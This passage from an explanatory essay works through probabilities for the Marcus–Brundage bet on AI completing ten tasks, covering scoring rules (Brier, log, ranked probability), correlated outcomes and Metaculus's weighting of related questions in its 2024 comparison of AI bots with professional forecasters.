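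A forecaster who can't tell which kind of panel to expect should average the forecasts for each. If the original panel and the strictest one are equally likely, the chance of at least eight tasks is 24%. The first ruling would then be evidence about the judges as well as about AI. If the judges accepted a discovery, the chance that they were the original, more lenient panel would rise from a half to two thirds, and the chance of at least eight tasks would rise to 63%.

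### Against the odds of the bet

Brundage's side of the bet breaks even at 91%, and no probability in the table is close to that. Even if the forecaster were certain of the fast scenario, the probability would be 89%. If the seven easier tasks were certain but the three hard ones kept their original chances, it would be 56%. The stakes are justified for Brundage only if he is nearly certain of fast progress and thinks each hard task is more likely than not. At 35%, his side has an expected loss of 0.65 × $20,000 − 0.35 × $2,000, or about $12,300, counting control of a donation as money.

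The Metaculus forecast of 17% for Brundage is about half the worked answer. Changing the scenario weights to 45% slow, 50% middle and 5% fast would reproduce it, as would keeping the original weights and assuming a four-in-five chance of the strictest panel. The 17% alone doesn't show whether the 54 forecasters doubted the technology or expected demanding judges, and a technical breakthrough would justify a different update in each case.

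### Scoring the forecast

When the panel rules, it will be possible to score each forecast. For a threshold question, the Brier score is

(p − o)²,

where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the answer is yes and 0 if it is no. The log score is −ln(q), where q is the probability that the forecaster gave to whatever happened. Lower is better for both.

| Forecast for Brundage | Brier if he wins | Brier if he loses | Log if he wins | Log if he loses |
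|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17% (Metaculus) | 0.69 | 0.03 | 1.77 | 0.19 |
| 24% (independence) | 0.57 | 0.06 | 1.42 | 0.28 |
| 35% (scenarios) | 0.42 | 0.12 | 1.05 | 0.43 |
| 91% (break-even) | 0.01 | 0.83 | 0.10 | 2.40 |

Both scores reward honesty. Someone who believes the chance is b but reports p can expect a Brier score of (p − b)² + b(1 − b), which is lowest when p equals b. The two scores differ in how they penalize extreme mistakes. Mowshowitz reproduces a forecast in which Claude put the chance of a proof of the Riemann hypothesis within 40 days at 0.05% and called anything above 0.5% badly miscalibrated. One of its mistakes was to ignore the possibility that someone was asking because a proof already existed. If a proof did appear, forecasts of 0.05% and 0.5% would get almost the same Brier scores, 0.999 and 0.990, but log scores of 7.6 and 5.3.

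A forecast without a probability can't be scored. In *Review of past predictions*, Marcus attached only the words "high confidence" to his forecast that no single system would solve more than four of the ten tasks by the end of 2025. He was right, but his Brier score would be 0.04 if he meant 80% and 0.0001 if he meant 99%.

The threshold question also discards information. AI could do seven tasks or two, and every forecast in the table would get the same score. The ranked probability score uses the whole count distribution:

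RPS = Σ [P(at least k) − oₖ]², for k from 1 to 10,

where oₖ is 1 if AI reaches at least k tasks and 0 otherwise. It is the sum of the Brier scores for ten threshold questions, so a forecast that puts its probability close to the actual count does better than one that puts it far away.

| Actual count | RPS, independent | RPS, three scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.92 | 1.71 |
| 7 | 0.31 | 0.46 |
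| 9 | 1.70 | 1.41 |

If the total is near the expected 6.6, the independent forecast will score better because it puts more probability there. The scenario forecast will score better if AI completes far more or far fewer tasks than expected.

The result of one bet can't settle which model is right. A win for Brundage is 1.45 times as likely under the scenarios, which give it a 35% chance, as under the other model, which gives it 24%. If he wins, someone who had thought the two models equally plausible should be only 59% confident in the scenarios. Telling the two probabilities apart reliably would take more than a hundred independent bets of this kind.

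### Why ten tasks are not ten tests

If AI progresses quickly, a forecaster who gave every task a high probability will look good on most of them for that one reason, so scoring the ten tasks separately does not produce a record of ten independent forecasts.

The size of the problem follows from the variance formula for the count. If n tasks each have probability p and every pair has an outcome correlation of r, the share of them that AI reaches has variance

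p(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)r] / n.

For independent tasks the variance would be p(1 − p) divided by their number. The correlated tasks are therefore as informative about the average as

n / [1 + (n − 1)r]

independent ones. With ten tasks and an r of 1/3, this effective number is 10/4, or 2.5. Adding more tasks hardly helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1/r, which is 3 in this case. In the worked example the correlations average about 0.14, and the ten tasks are worth about 4.4 independent ones.

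The formula applies directly to a comparison between two forecasters if one is more optimistic than the other by the same amount on every task. The difference between their Brier scores on a task is then a linear function of the outcome, so the differences are as strongly correlated as the outcomes. If each forecaster is more optimistic on half of the tasks, the effects of shared luck partly cancel, and the ten tasks give stronger evidence about who is better. These effects cancel very little for Marcus and Brundage, because they disagree in the same direction about nearly every task.

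Metaculus faced this problem in 2024, when it compared AI forecasting bots with a group of ten professional forecasters. Some of its questions were closely related. It had asked, for example, which of 15 countries would confirm infections with a strain of mpox, and an outbreak that spread would turn many of those answers to yes together. Metaculus responded by giving correlated questions less weight. When it repeated a question, the second version counted for a half, the third for a third, and so on. In a group of N logically related questions, such as whether one quantity would exceed several different levels, each question got a weight of

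log₂(N + 1) / (N + 1).

Three such questions count for half each, or 1.5 in total. Ten would count for about 3.1 in total, between the 2.5 and the 4.4 above. But the tasks in the bet are not logically related in this sense, and Metaculus chose the weights by judgement for questions that were merely similar. For long lists, the formula's total also keeps growing slowly with N, while the effective number levels off at 1/r.

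Metaculus then tested whether each bot differed from the professionals, using the sum of the weights in place of the number of questions, which widened the margins of error. The weights also changed the rankings. One bot rose from 13th to 6th because three bad forecasts about geomagnetic storms now counted as one and a half, and another fell from 18th to 36th despite having answered more than a hundred questions. Metaculus took these large moves as a sign of how much noise remained. It also acknowledges that reasonable people would choose different weights and that its method does not fully capture the correlations.

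It left out questions that had resolved early because including them would favour forecasters who gave high probabilities. Imagine 100 questions about whether something will happen within ten years, each with a 20% chance. After one year, about two will have resolved yes and none can have resolved no, so a forecaster who said 50% to everything will be ahead of one who correctly said 20%. Before the end of 2027, counting only those of the bet's ten tasks that AI has clearly done would favour Brundage in the same way, while counting every unfinished task as a failure would favour Marcus.
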